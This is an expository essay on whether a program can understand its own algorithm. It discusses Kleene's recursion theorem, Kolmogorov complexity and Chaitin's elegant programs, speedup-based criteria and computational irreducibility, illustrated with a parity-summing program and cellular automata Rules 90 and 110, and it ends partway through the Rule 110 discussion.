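# When a program understands its own algorithm: shorter description, faster prediction and self-intervention as criteria

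## What the question asks, and why having the source code is not enough

A computer program is a finite text of instructions. A program can print its own text, measure its length or search it for a particular line, as it can with any other data. Whether it then understands the algorithm it runs is a question in computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can and cannot compute. The question also interests philosophers who write about understanding and researchers in agent foundations, who study in the abstract how a system could reason about a world that contains it.

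Here, a program knows something if it can produce the right answer on request, whether or not it is aware. A program can therefore know its whole source code and still be able to answer almost no questions about what the code will do. There are three formal proposals for what is missing: a description of the behaviour that is shorter than the code, a way to answer questions about the behaviour faster than by running the program, and correct predictions of what a change to the code would do.

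### Text, function and run

Take a small program, P, that receives a whole number n, adds up the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and reports whether the total is even:

```
total = 0
for i = 1 to n:  total = total + i
if total is even, output "even"; otherwise output "odd"
```

P's text is those three lines. The function P computes pairs each input with an output: 1 with "odd", 2 with "odd", 3 with "even", and so on without end. Many other programs compute the same function, some without a loop. A run is the execution of P on one particular input. When n is 5, the total passes through 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, and P outputs "odd".

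Having one of these does not mean having the others. A child who copies out the three lines has the text but may not know what the program outputs for n = 1,000. Somebody with a complete log of the run on 5 can't work out what happens on 6 unless they also know the rule that produced the log.

A program's running time is the number of elementary steps it takes on a given input. If each pass through the loop counts as one step, P takes n steps, so an input of one billion requires a billion steps. Yet the total is even exactly when the last two binary digits of n are equal, as the first eight cases illustrate.

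| n | n in binary | Total | Output of P | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01 | 1 | odd | different |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | odd | different |
| 3 | 11 | 6 | even | equal |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | even | equal |
| 5 | 101 | 15 | odd | different |
| 6 | 110 | 21 | odd | different |
| 7 | 111 | 28 | even | equal |
| 8 | 1000 | 36 | even | equal |

The pattern holds for every n. The total is n(n+1)/2, which is even exactly when n(n+1) is divisible by 4. Only one of n and n+1 is even, so that one must be divisible by 4. If it is n, then n ends in 00 in binary, and if it is n+1, then n ends in 11. The pattern follows from P's text, although neither it nor this proof is written there.

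### How a program gets hold of its own text

A program can obtain its complete text, though this looks doubtful at first. Michael Sipser explains the doubt in *Recursion Theorem and Logic*, a lecture at MIT. A program can print "Hello, world" by storing the phrase, but it cannot print itself by storing its whole text, because a program is always longer than anything stored inside it. The stored copy would need a stored copy of its own, and so on forever.

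Sipser solves this by building the program from two parts, A and B, which run in that order. He starts with a simple routine, q, that turns any string into a program that prints the string. In most languages this takes little more than putting quotation marks around the string and the word "print" in front. Then he writes B, which reads whatever string is in memory, applies q to it, puts the result in front of the string, and prints the whole. He makes A last, by applying q to the text of B, so A is a program that prints B.

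When the combined program runs, A leaves the text of B in memory. B reads this text and applies q to it, which yields the text of A, because Sipser made A by applying q to the text of B. B then joins the two texts and prints the whole program. The construction isn't circular, because although A contains a copy of B, B computes the text of A from what A left in memory.

The trick also works in English. Consider this instruction:

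> Write out the next phrase twice, putting the second copy in quotation marks: "Write out the next phrase twice, putting the second copy in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the same line, although no word in it refers to the whole line.

Printing is only one thing to do with a text. The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result, his second recursion theorem, in 1938, before there were computers to run it on. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, states it for any ordinary programming language. Write p(a, d) for the output of a program p on the two inputs a and d. Then for every two-input program p there is a one-input program e such that, for every input d,

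e(d) = p(e, d).

Running e on an input gives the same result as running p on e's text and that input. If p outputs its first input and ignores the second, e prints its own text. If p checks whether its two inputs are the same, e outputs 1 when given its own text and 0 for any other input.

The proof uses a specialiser s, which takes a two-input program and a value for the first input, and produces the text of a one-input program with that value built in. Running s(p, a) on d therefore gives p(a, d). Define a two-input program r by r(x, d) = p(s(x, x), d), and let e be s(r, r). Running e on d gives r(r, d), by the definition of s. This equals p(s(r, r), d), by the definition of r, which is p(e, d) because e is s(r, r).

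Jones examined how many steps this takes, which Kleene had no reason to do. A program built this way assembles a copy of itself before it reads its input, and then runs p. In a tiny language with no loops, where a program can pass around pointers to pieces of text without copying them symbol by symbol, the assembly takes a constant number of steps. In a cruder language that moves strings between registers one symbol at a time, Jones used a variant of Kleene's construction due to Lawrence Moss and counted between 20,000 and 40,000 steps for a small p. That is a lot of set-up for a program that may then do very little, but it does not grow with the input. The construction also makes the program longer, because e, printed in full, contains the instructions of p and of the specialiser twice, once to run and once as quoted data.

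So P could easily be given access to its own source code. A version of P with Kleene's machinery added would run in n steps plus a constant, and could print or inspect its three lines and the added machinery at any point.

### Fitting inside one's own head

The same machinery is relevant to a concern in agent foundations. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their environment, points out that such an agent would have to model itself in every detail to model its surroundings in every detail. The self-model would then have to be as big as the whole agent, so it could not fit inside the agent.

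The recursion theorem answers this for source code. The program needs to contain only enough information to rebuild its full text, and the rebuilt copy sits in working memory, outside the program. John Case, in *Directions for Computability Theory Beyond Pure Mathematical*, compares this to a mirror in which the program sees its own code exactly and uses the image as one more piece of data. Case argues that there is no infinite regress because the program projects the copy outside itself.

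The worry is partly right. The copy takes up memory and describes only the program, while the memory at any given moment also holds the input, the intermediate results and the copy itself. A machine with a fixed amount of memory cannot use part of it to record, symbol by symbol, everything the whole might hold, because the part has fewer possible states than the whole. Under the forum version of *Embedded Agency*, one reader objected that many fractals contain exact miniatures of themselves. Another replied that this takes infinitely many points and that real computers have finite memory. The reply seems right, but the recursion theorem does not rely on miniatures, since its program texts are finite and the copy is full size.

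The survey uses self-printing techniques in one example, where an agent and its universe refer to each other's source code. It also describes a difficulty that has little to do with size, which it calls logical uncertainty. An agent might know the correct physics and starting conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. A program with a perfect copy of its own source code can have the same difficulty.

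### What the text leaves out

Case describes the achievement more strongly, saying that a program of Kleene's kind has "a perfect self-model" and calling such programs self-knowing. He wants to find out what this self-knowledge is good for, and his favourite result comes from his student Jim Royer. Some programming languages have Kleene's construction but no way to express "if this, then that, otherwise the other", while others have the conditional but not the construction. Any language with both can express every control structure. This result shows what self-reference adds to a language, but it concerns what programmers can build, and Case admits that an insightful characterisation of the recursion theorem itself has been elusive.

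*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this loose language. It restates the theorem in a related form, which says that for any computable way of transforming programs, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. The paper glosses this as a program that "knows its own index (source code)", which is accurate if read literally, because the source code is what the program knows.

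A program that has its own text can always run it on a universal machine, a single program that takes the text of any program and an input and produces whatever that program would have produced. In principle, this lets the program find its output on any input on which it halts. But a universal machine that works through the text instruction by instruction takes at least as long as the program itself, and usually longer. For P and an input of one billion, it goes through the loop a billion times, so having the text saves no time.

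A program that uses the method on itself can run forever or become much slower. Suppose it tries to find its output on the current input by running its own text on that input. The simulated copy does the same, and so does the copy inside it, so the program never stops. Jones lists this among the corner cases of the theorem. He also recalls a 1989 experiment he took part in, with a program that computed factorials by running its own text on the next smaller number. The program stopped, but to compute n! the interpreter had to interpret itself n levels deep, so the running time grew exponentially with n instead of the expected linear growth. The solution was to add a direct way to refer to the running program to the language.

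Nor can any program take an arbitrary program's source code and input and always determine correctly whether that program would stop or run forever. This result is called the undecidability of the halting problem. The usual proof assumes such a predictor exists and constructs a program that computes the prediction about itself, then does the opposite. Rice's theorem extends the result to every yes-or-no question about the function a program computes, except those with the same answer for all programs.

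Both theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but neither prevents somebody from understanding a particular one, so they don't show that self-understanding is hopeless. For example, P clearly stops after n passes, and two binary digits determine its output.

Programs that reason about their own knowledge face a further limit. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, considers an idealised machine that knows facts of arithmetic and facts about what it knows. Earlier work had shown that such a machine cannot know both exactly which program it is and that everything it knows is true. It can know that it is truthful and that it is some program. Alexander uses Kleene's theorem to construct a machine that knows exactly which code is its own and is in fact truthful, but does not know that it is truthful. The result is about ideal reasoners with no time limit,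 so it has little bearing on a program as simple as P. Still, it counts against the idea that knowing its own code gives a program the rest of self-knowledge.

### Three candidate criteria

The first proposal is that a program understands its algorithm when it has a description of what the algorithm does that is shorter than the code. For P, the description "the last two binary digits are equal" probably takes fewer symbols than the three lines with the loop when both are written in the same language, though P is so short that the difference is small. The natural measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

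A different test, based on speed, is whether a program can answer questions about its own behaviour in substantially fewer steps than running itself would take. P's two-digit rule does very well on this test. One billion ends in 00 in binary, so P can predict the output "even" without running the loop.

On the remaining proposal, a program understands its algorithm when it correctly predicts what would happen if someone changed only one part of its workings. For example, if P's total started at 1 instead of 0, every answer would flip. If the loop added i times i instead of i, no answer would change, because a number and its square are either both even or both odd. The two-digit rule doesn't help predict either result, because it contains neither a total nor a loop.

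## A description shorter than the code

The case for the criterion starts from people's tendency to prefer the scientific theory that explains the most with the least. The mathematician Chaitin (2006), in *The Halting Probability Omega*, treats a theory as a program and the observations it explains as the program's output. He takes the idea from Leibniz, who in 1686 imagined somebody marking a sheet of paper with ink spots at random. Some equation passes through all the spots wherever they fall, so the existence of an equation doesn't show that the spots follow a law. They follow one only if the equation is simple. Chaitin, who writes in *Epistemology as Information Theory* that "comprehension is compression", measures simplicity by the size of the program in bits. A theory explains its data only if the program is much shorter than the data, because for any data there is a program that just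 lists them.

In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), the philosopher Wilkenfeld turned the slogan into an account of what it takes for a person to understand something. He starts with students cramming for a logic exam. They may be able to recite more facts than their teacher, including a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that the teacher has never memorized. But the teacher, unlike the students, can rebuild the derivation from a few basic facts and rules. On Wilkenfeld's account, a person understands something when they have such a compact store, which he calls a representational kernel, and can generate the needed information from it. He recalls a fellow graduate student who memorized a whole proof and would have been lost if he had forgotten even a trivial step.

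Wilkenfeld's definition compares people. One person understands a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they can generate more information of the kind useful there from an accurate and shorter description. For the measure of length he borrows a method from statistics, minimum description length, which adds two numbers:

L(M) + L(D | M).

L(M) is the length of a general hypothesis, or model, M. L(D | M) is the length of the extra information needed to recover the data D exactly from M.

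A plain list of P's outputs on the inputs from 1 to 1,000,000 takes 1,000,000 bits, one per output. The two-digit rule takes about 80 characters, or roughly 660 bits, and needs only the length of the list to reproduce it. P's own three lines of code do the same in about 100 characters, or under 800 bits. By this measure, P's code is already an excellent theory of P's behaviour, and the two-digit rule is only about 15 characters shorter.

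### Objections from the philosophy of understanding

A text can be shortened without anyone learning about its subject, as when a program makes a .zip file. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) contrasts Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws, with a stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand. Both shorten the record, but only Kepler could predict where Venus would be next month.

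Queloz and Beckmann reply that all compression exploits some structure, and that one should ask which. A .zip program finds repeated strings and frequent symbols, which are real but shallow patterns in the file. The stenographer exploits patterns in Brahe's notation, while Kepler exploits patterns in the motion of the planets. Queloz and Beckmann therefore reject Chaitin's claim that compression is the same as understanding. They hold that understanding a domain means having a mental model of how its parts relate. Such a model makes the domain predictable, and whatever is predictable needs no separate storage, so compression follows from understanding. This account keeps the link between the two, but it requires a mental model, and counting bits can't show whether there is one.

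Wilkenfeld considers a similar case, in which somebody remembers a quick rule for a run of similar symbols in a proof and learns the rest by rote. He agrees that this adds no understanding, but defends his account on the grounds that it concerns people, who could hardly rebuild a proof from a pattern of symbols, although a computer could. This defence seems fair for human understanding, but it fails for programs, because they can rebuild a proof this way.

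Another objection, from Paul Humphreys, is that the most compact version of a theory can be the hardest to follow. The Sheffer stroke, written A ↑ B, means "not both A and B". It can replace "and", "or", "not" and every other connective of propositional logic, and Jean Nicod showed in 1917 that a single axiom written with it is enough for the whole system. Hardly anyone finds logic clearer this way. Wilkenfeld answers that for most people such a system is something to memorize and compresses nothing. Queloz and Beckmann give a better answer using the two-part sum. The stroke shortens the list of connectives but lengthens almost every formula written with it. For example, "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). They add that the discovery was a real advance for people studying logic itself rather than reasoning with it. How much a description compresses therefore depends on what it is used for.

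Many philosophers think that length is the wrong measure of understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a common view that people who understand something grasp what depends on what. *Compressing Graphs* (Morales Carbonell, 2023) discusses Georgi Gardiner's thought experiment about two robots with the same information on a topic. One stores it as a list of statements, and the other stores it with explicit links between them. Gardiner judges the second robot better off, though it need not store less. Morales Carbonell concludes that a theory of understanding should combine structure with compression. Wilkenfeld grants that knowing the dependencies is usually a good way to compress, but denies that understanding requires the ability to adapt what one has understood. On his view, someone could understand a proof in one system of logic without being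 able to rework it for another.

Wilkenfeld argues that short descriptions are useful because memory is limited and because a simple hypothesis is less likely to fit noise in the data. Queloz and Beckmann add that people need to show others that they understand and to teach them, and that short principles make both easier. These reasons matter little for a program with access to its own code, because it has already stored the code, the outputs contain no noise, and it may have nobody to teach. If a short self-description is valuable to a program, it is probably because of something that tends to come with shortness.

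### Same text, same function, chosen features

"A description shorter than the code" can mean at least three things, and P gets a different result on each.

The description might be a shorter encoding of the same text. P's three lines contain the word "total" four times and "output" twice, so a compressor could replace the repeats with shorter marks, though the saving would be slight on a text this small. Decompressing the file returns only the same three lines, so it doesn't help a reader who couldn't already use them to predict P's output on one billion.

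The description might instead be a shorter program for the same function. The two-digit rule is such a program, and it gives the right output for every input. To accept it as a description of P, though, we need a proof that the two programs always agree. A few lines of algebra are enough for P, but by Rice's theorem no single method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. The rule also leaves out everything about how P works, including how long P takes to run.

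Finally, the description might be right only about chosen features. "Half the outputs are even" is shorter than the two-digit rule and is enough to answer a question about the average, though it doesn't determine the output for input 6. "It stops after n passes" is about as short and gives the number of passes, which the rule leaves out.

### How much shorter a description can be

Kolmogorov complexity makes the same-text reading precise. Choose a programming language and write programs as strings of binary digits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x is then the length of the shortest program that outputs x:

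K(x) = min { |p| : p outputs x },

where |p| is the length of p in bits. Changing the language changes K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever x is, because one can always put an interpreter for the old language in front of the program. K(x) is also never much greater than the length of x, since a program can simply contain x and print it. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) compares the shortest program to the smallest compressed file from which software could restore the original.

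Most texts have no description much shorter than themselves, and counting is enough to prove it. There are 2ⁿ binary texts of n digits. The number of programs shorter than n bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1,

which is one too few. With three digits, for example, there are eight texts but only seven shorter programs, even if the empty program counts. Each program outputs at most one text, so at least one text has no shorter program. A program that saves more than k bits must have fewer than n − k bits, and there are only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1 of those. Fewer than one text in 2ᵏ can therefore have such a program. Fewer than one in 1,024 shrinks by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20.

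Unlike most possible texts, source code usually compresses well, because programmers repeat words and patterns. A function is less likely to have a short description. There are 2ᴺ ways to assign "even" or "odd" to the numbers from 1 to N, and for nearly all of them no program is much shorter than the list of N answers, though P's function is a rare exception.

### Why no program can compute the shortest length

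A program that computed K(x) for any text x would be useful, but none can exist. The obvious method is to run every program shorter than x and see which ones output x. Some of those programs never stop, however, and nobody can always tell them from the slow ones. That alone doesn't rule out a cleverer method. The proof that no method works adapts an old puzzle about language, which Bertrand Russell published and credited to G. G. Berry. Chaitin's version in *The Berry Paradox* is "the first positive integer that cannot be specified in less than a billion words". This phrase has only 14 words, yet it seems to specify a number that no phrase of under a billion words can specify.

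In English one can blame the vagueness of "specify". Kolmogorov complexity is not vague, so the blame has to fall elsewhere. Suppose that a program C computes K(x) for every x. Then somebody could write a program B that works as follows:

1. Go through all binary texts in order of length.
2. Use C to compute the Kolmogorov complexity of each.
3. Print the first text whose complexity is greater than 1,000,000, and stop.

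Such a text exists, because there are only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer and they can't output every text. B consists of C, a few instructions for the search, and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 binary digits. If C and the instructions take 100,000 bits, B has about 100,020. But B outputs a text that no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so a C of this size can't exist. The same argument rules out a longer C, because B could use a number larger than a million, and each doubling of that number adds only one digit to B.

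A program can still approach K(x) from above. It runs all the shorter programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and records the length of the shortest one that has output x so far. The recorded length can only fall, and it eventually reaches K(x). But this procedure gives no way to confirm that it has, because a shorter program may still be running and might yet halt with output x.

### Elegant programs

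Chaitin calls a program elegant if no shorter program in the same language produces the same output. *Elegant Lisp Programs* notes that every task has at least one elegant program and perhaps several. There are infinitely many possible outputs, and so infinitely many elegant programs, but Chaitin proved that any formal system can prove only finitely many of them elegant.

A formal system here is a set of axioms and rules from which a program can mechanically generate every theorem, one after another. Assume that the system proves only true statements. Now write a program, the searcher, that does the following:

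1. It generates the theorems of the system one at a time.
2. It ignores all of them except those of the form "program q is elegant".
3. When it finds such a theorem about a program q longer than the searcher itself, it runs q and gives q's output as its own.

Suppose the searcher finds such a q. The searcher then has the same output as q but is shorter, so q is not elegant. This means the system has proved a false statement, which contradicts the assumption. So the searcher never finds such a q, and the system cannot prove that any program longer than the searcher is elegant.

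If the shortest program that generates the theorems has N bits and the rest of the searcher takes c bits, the system cannot prove that any program longer than N + c bits is elegant. It can therefore prove only finitely many programs elegant. Chaitin loosely summarizes the result by saying that one needs an N-bit theory to show that an N-bit program is elegant. An earlier paper of his, from 1974, contains a related theorem that he describes as analogous to Berry's paradox.

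The programs in this proof take no input, but P does. To cover programs like P, we can call a program elegant for its function if no shorter program computes the same function, and have the searcher run q on the input the searcher received. The rest of the proof stays the same.

So a program that contains its own proof system can rarely prove itself elegant. The part that generates theorems takes at least N bits. If the rest takes more than c bits, the whole program is longer than N + c bits, and its proof system cannot prove it elegant. The constant c covers only the few instructions that filter theorems and run q, so any program that does much besides proving theorems exceeds the limit. A stronger proof system raises the limit but also makes the program longer.

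The criterion requires a shorter description, which a program may well find, but not a proof that it is the shortest possible. P could find the two-digit rule and prove that it agrees with the loop. Chaitin's theorem means that, beyond a certain size, a program cannot prove that a description it has found is the shortest or, after a long and unsuccessful search, that no shorter one exists.

### Padding and elegance

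If we add a thousand lines to P that never run, for instance under the condition "if 1 = 2", the padded program still computes the same function. A program that deletes those lines has found a description less than one three-hundredth as long as its code, so it easily passes the same-function test. If the padding is repetitive, an ordinary compressor will also pass the same-text test. But deleting the padding leaves P's three lines and doesn't explain what the loop does. Recognizing that code under "if 1 = 2" never runs takes no real knowledge, but unused code is sometimes harder to recognize. If a line runs only when some unproved conjecture is false, for example, removing it safely does take real knowledge.

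Elegant programs have the opposite problem. No shorter program computes the same function, so they can never understand themselves by the same-function test. Suppose the two-digit rule is elegant for its function in some language. A program that consists of this rule then fails the test, even though P, which does the same job slowly, can pass by finding the rule and using it as a self-model.

A defender of Chaitin could object that he compares a theory with the data it explains, not with another theory. By that standard, an elegant program is the best possible theory of its output. Padding then adds only a few bits to the theory, and an elegant program can still meet the criterion. But P's source code meets it too, since it compresses a million outputs into under 800 bits. Any finite program with unlimited outputs of unlimited variety would pass, simply because it has its code. The criterion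 therefore rewards a program just for having its source code when the, description is compared with behaviour, and for removing useless code when the comparison is with the code itself.

The chosen-features reading deals with elegance fairly well. Suppose an elegant program prints a patternless binary text of a million digits. No shorter program prints the same text, but "it prints a million digits, about half of them 1" is a short and true description. The program's elegance even implies that about half the digits are 1. If 60 per cent were 1, a code that gave more common patterns shorter symbols could reduce the text to about 971,000 bits, and a shorter program would exist. The description counts for almost nothing in the two-part sum, because recovering the digits still takes about a million bits, but someone who only wants to know how many 1s to expect doesn't need to recover them.

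Padding is a harder problem, because adding a thousand useless lines to the code makes it easier for any description to be shorter than the code, even a description of only chosen features. The description could instead be compared with the shortest program for the same function, but that length can't be computed in general. The features also need to be chosen with care. "Every output is a word" is true of P and very short, but nearly worthless. Wilkenfeld's definition guards against this by requiring information of a kind that is useful in the context. Fixing the queries in advance could give a program's self-model a similar safeguard, but then the main test would be whether the self-model answers those queries correctly. Its length would matter chiefly for ruling out a stored list of answers.

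### Knowing and memorizing

A proposal of April 2026 uses length for exactly this purpose. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, compares the length of a system's description with the number of different outputs it can produce. For a system S, he defines

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S),

where C(S) is the length of the full description, program and data together, and N(S) is the number of independent outputs. Two outputs are independent if having one does not help to describe the other more briefly. Choi then considers what happens as the domain grows, for example as the numbers to be multiplied get longer. A system memorizes if its description grows along with its outputs. It knows if its description stays the same length while the number of independent outputs grows without limit.

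His main example is multiplication. A table of the 100 products of single digits takes about 700 bits, so the ratio is about 0.01. At the same 7 bits per entry, a table for the numbers up to 100 takes 70,000 bits, and the ratio falls to about 0.0002. The school method works for numbers of any length and takes about 800 bits, made up of the single-digit table and about 100 bits of rules for carrying and for splitting numbers into digits. For two d-digit numbers, its ratio is about 6.6d/800, which grows without limit as d increases. Choi also classifies electronic circuits that add. An adder for longer numbers needs proportionally more parts, so the ratio stays roughly constant, and he concludes that the circuits compute sums without knowing addition.

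The measure handles both hard cases, bloated programs and elegant ones. Choi says that a bloated but correct program can still know its domain, since padding adds a fixed number of bits and the ratio still grows. An elegant program can pass as easily as any other. His distinction is real and explains what is wrong with a self-model that stores past runs and looks them up.

One weakness is that P can never count as knowing anything, however long its inputs are, because it has only two outputs, "even" and "odd", so N(P) is at most 2. Choi also counts outputs for a logic gate, and gets two. For adders and multiplication he counts pairs of inputs instead, and P would pass if he counted its inputs. He argues that a fixed rule cannot compress long, patternless inputs into short outputs, so the outputs must be about as varied as the inputs. P is a counterexample, because it turns a number of any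 length into one word. The argument works for rules that preserve most of the information in their input but fails for yes-or-no questions, which are a large part of what one might ask about a program.

The ratio doesn't measure correctness either. Choi treats correctness as a separate matter that depends on the domain, so a program that gives an endless variety of wrong answers can score as highly as one that multiplies. He also limits his claim to knowing a domain and leaves understanding, which he identifies with constructing and modifying the rule, to later work. A program that multiplies therefore knows multiplication in his sense even if it can't answer any questions about its own algorithm.

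One could instead apply the measure to the self-model and ask whether a description of fixed length answers an unlimited range of queries about the program. That would rule out the stored list, but a self-model consisting of the source code and an interpreter would pass, provided the queries had enough different answers, even though it would be no faster than P itself. The length of a description does not determine how long it takes to get an answer from it. *Compression is Comprehension* (Zenil, 2019) defends Chaitin's slogan but also describes scientific models as reaching their result faster than the phenomenon itself does.

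## Answering questions about one's behaviour faster than running oneself

A self-model made of P's source code and an interpreter is short but no faster than P, so the speed criterion rules it out. On this proposal, a program understands its algorithm if its self-model answers a stated class of queries correctly in a number of steps that grows more slowly than the program's own running time. Write t(n) for the number of steps the program takes on input n, and s(n) for the number its self-model takes to answer a query about that run. The requirement is then

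s(n) / t(n) → 0 as n grows.

The two-digit rule meets the faster-prediction criterion for P's output. Even if the self-model has to read every binary digit of n to reach the last two, it reads only 30 digits when n is one billion and 40 when n is one trillion, while P's running time grows a thousandfold.

The definition compares growth rates because a speedup by a constant factor depends too much on the machine. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, recall a theorem about Turing machines, the simple tape-reading devices used as a standard model of a computer. If a Turing machine takes t(n) steps on an input of n symbols, then for any fraction ε, however small, another machine can do the same job in εt(n) + n steps. A self-model that is ten times faster than its program may therefore just be running on a better machine. The choice of machine can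 also change the growth rate. Deciding whether a text of n symbols reads the same backwards takes about n² steps on a machine with one tape but only about n on a machine with two, so the program and its self-model should run on the same kind of machine. Zwirn and Delahaye add that speed means little for a single result, because the fastest way to produce any fixed text d is an instruction to print d.

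### Four choices

Whether P passes still depends on four choices that the definition leaves open.

The criterion depends partly on which queries count. The output on n has only two digits, and the final total takes one multiplication, because it equals n(n+1)/2. But the answer to "list every value the total goes through" has n entries, and no program can write n entries in fewer than n steps. P therefore fails on that query however well it understands its own loop. A fair test uses only queries whose answers are much shorter than the run.

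Another choice is what share of the answers must be right. A self-model that always answers "even" is right about half of P's inputs and needs no computation. One that answers "even" only for multiples of 4, and gives no other answers, is never wrong but leaves three quarters of the inputs unanswered. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) has an example that makes the choice difficult. Take a function f that has no shortcut, and define g so that g(2i − 1) = f(i) and g(2i) = 1. The even-numbered values of g need no computation, and the rest are as hard to compute as f. A self-model for g can easily get half the answers but may never get the other half faster than by running the program.

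Finding the shortcut also takes time. Suppose P needs a trillion steps of searching to find the two-digit rule and prove it. For a single query about one billion, running the loop would have been faster. After about a thousand such queries, the search has saved as many steps as it took, and for inputs well above a trillion, a single query is enough. Because P searches only once, the length of the search eventually stops mattering. P could instead build a table of past outputs. One run on N passes through every smaller total, so P can fill in the table for all inputs up to N in about N steps and then look answers up quickly. But extending the table always takes more running. If preparation time doesn't count, the table meets the criterion for every input it covers, although it contains only the results of old runs.

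Finally, the self-model's speed has to be compared with that of either P itself or the best program for the same function. The two-digit rule is much faster than P. No self-model can give the output on every input faster than the best program, because it would itself be a program for that function. A program that already consists of the two-digit rule therefore fails on this query, just as elegant programs failed the test of length. It can still pass on other queries, such as how many of the first N inputs get the answer "even". Running the rule on each input takes at least N steps, but the count is also twice the quotient of N divided by 4, plus one if the remainder is 3, which can be calculated directly.

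Comparing the self-model with the program's own running time has a weakness too. If P first counted to n² for no reason, the old loop alone would qualify as a shortcut, though skipping a useless count takes little understanding. Comparing it with the fastest program for the same function is stricter, but Manuel Blum proved that some functions have no fastest program. Zwirn restricts his theory to functions that have one, up to a constant factor, and expects these to cover the problems people meet in practice. The program's own running time seems the better standard for judging what it knows of its own algorithm, provided one also says where the saving comes from.

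### Processes that may have no shortcut

A program may fail the test because it hasn't found a shortcut or because none exists. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls the second case computational irreducibility. If a process is irreducible, the only way to learn its state after n steps is to go through all n. Wolfram conjectured that most processes are like this. Krumm and Müller (2021) point out in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* that his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002) gives many examples but no exact definition.

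Zwirn and Delahaye set out to supply one. They first noticed that the informal idea is too strict if one takes it literally. A program could run the process with every 0 and 1 swapped and swap them back at the end. It would avoid all the original states and save no time. So their definition has to allow paths that stay close to the original, and it does so in stages, for any function f of a whole number n:

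1. An enumerating program for f computes f(n) by writing down f(1), f(2) and so on, in order, up to f(n). It is efficient if no other enumerating program is faster by more than a constant factor.
2. A program approximates an enumerating program if it writes down, in order, data r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, such that one fixed converter can turn each rᵢ into f(i) in much less time than the efficient enumerating program takes per value on average.
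3. The function f is irreducible if every program that computes f approximates an enumerating program.

From this they prove what Wolfram's idea suggests, that no program computes an irreducible function faster than an efficient enumerating program does, apart from constant factors. Because f is irreducible, any program M that computes it writes down the data rᵢ along the way. Pausing M each time an rᵢ appears, to convert it to f(i) and write that down, gives an enumerating program that takes hardly longer than M. Since no enumerating program is faster than the efficient one, M can't be faster either.

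The requirement of "much less time" proved too strict. When the values are long, writing one down can take as long as an average stage of the computation, so no converter is fast enough. Zwirn's 2013 revision lets the converter take about as long as an average stage. It also distinguishes strongly irreducible functions, for which the condition holds at every n, from irreducible ones, for which it holds at infinitely many n. If f is strongly irreducible, the function g above is of the weaker kind.

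P's function is not irreducible in either sense, because the two-digit rule gives the output for one billion without computing any earlier output. Powers of 3 are a less extreme case, because repeated squaring skips most of the earlier powers but not all of them. One can reach 3¹⁶ by squaring four times, from 3 to 9, 81, 6,561 and 43,046,721, instead of multiplying by 3 fifteen times.

When Zwirn and Delahaye wrote, nobody had proved any particular function irreducible, and they ended with a list of candidates. It includes the nth prime number, n factorial and 2ⁿ in decimal notation. The last looks like a poor choice, since repeated squaring works for powers of 2 as well. The list also includes two simple cellular automata, Rule 30 and Rule 110, which have remained more plausible candidates.

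### Rule 90 and Rule 110

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that are all updated together at every step. Each cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1, and otherwise 0. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, describes Rule 110 almost as briefly: a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Here are the first steps of each from a single 1, with dots for zeros:

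```
step   Rule 90            Rule 110
 0     .......1.......    .......1
 1     ......1.1......    ......11
 2     .....1...1.....    .....111
 3     ....1.1.1.1....    ....11.1
 4     ...1.......1...    ...11111
 5     ..1.1.....1.1..    ..11...1
 6     .1...1...1...1.    .111..11
 7     1.1.1.1.1.1.1.1    11.1.111
```

Rule 90 has a shortcut. Each cell's new value is the sum of its two neighbours, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. After two steps, a cell is the sum of the cells two places to its left and right, plus its own original value twice, which cancels out. Two steps can therefore be replaced by one jump that adds the cells two places away on each side. By the same argument, one jump can replace four steps by adding the cells four places away, and likewise for every power of two. Any other number of steps takes one jump for each 1 in its binary form. One billion has thirteen 1s in binary,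 so thirteen jumps over the row replace a billion steps.

If the starting row contains a single 1, finding one cell is quicker still. In row n, the cell 2j places from the left end of the pattern is 1 exactly when every 1 in the binary form of j has a 1 in the same place in n. The cells at odd distances are 0. For n = 6, or 110 in binary, the 1s are at j = 0, 2, 4 and 6, which matches the picture. For n = 1,000,000,000, finding a cell this way means comparing 30 binary digits, whereas filling in the rows one by one takes about n², or a billion billion, cell updates.

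No one has found anything like this for Rule 110, for good reason. Cook showed that Rule 110 can simulate any Turing machine if the starting row encodes the machine and its input. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that the slowdown is only polynomial, that is, bounded by a fixed power of the machine's running time, and not exponential as it once seemed. Predicting t steps of Rule 110 from a given starting row is therefore P-complete, as *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, a 2011 survey, states.

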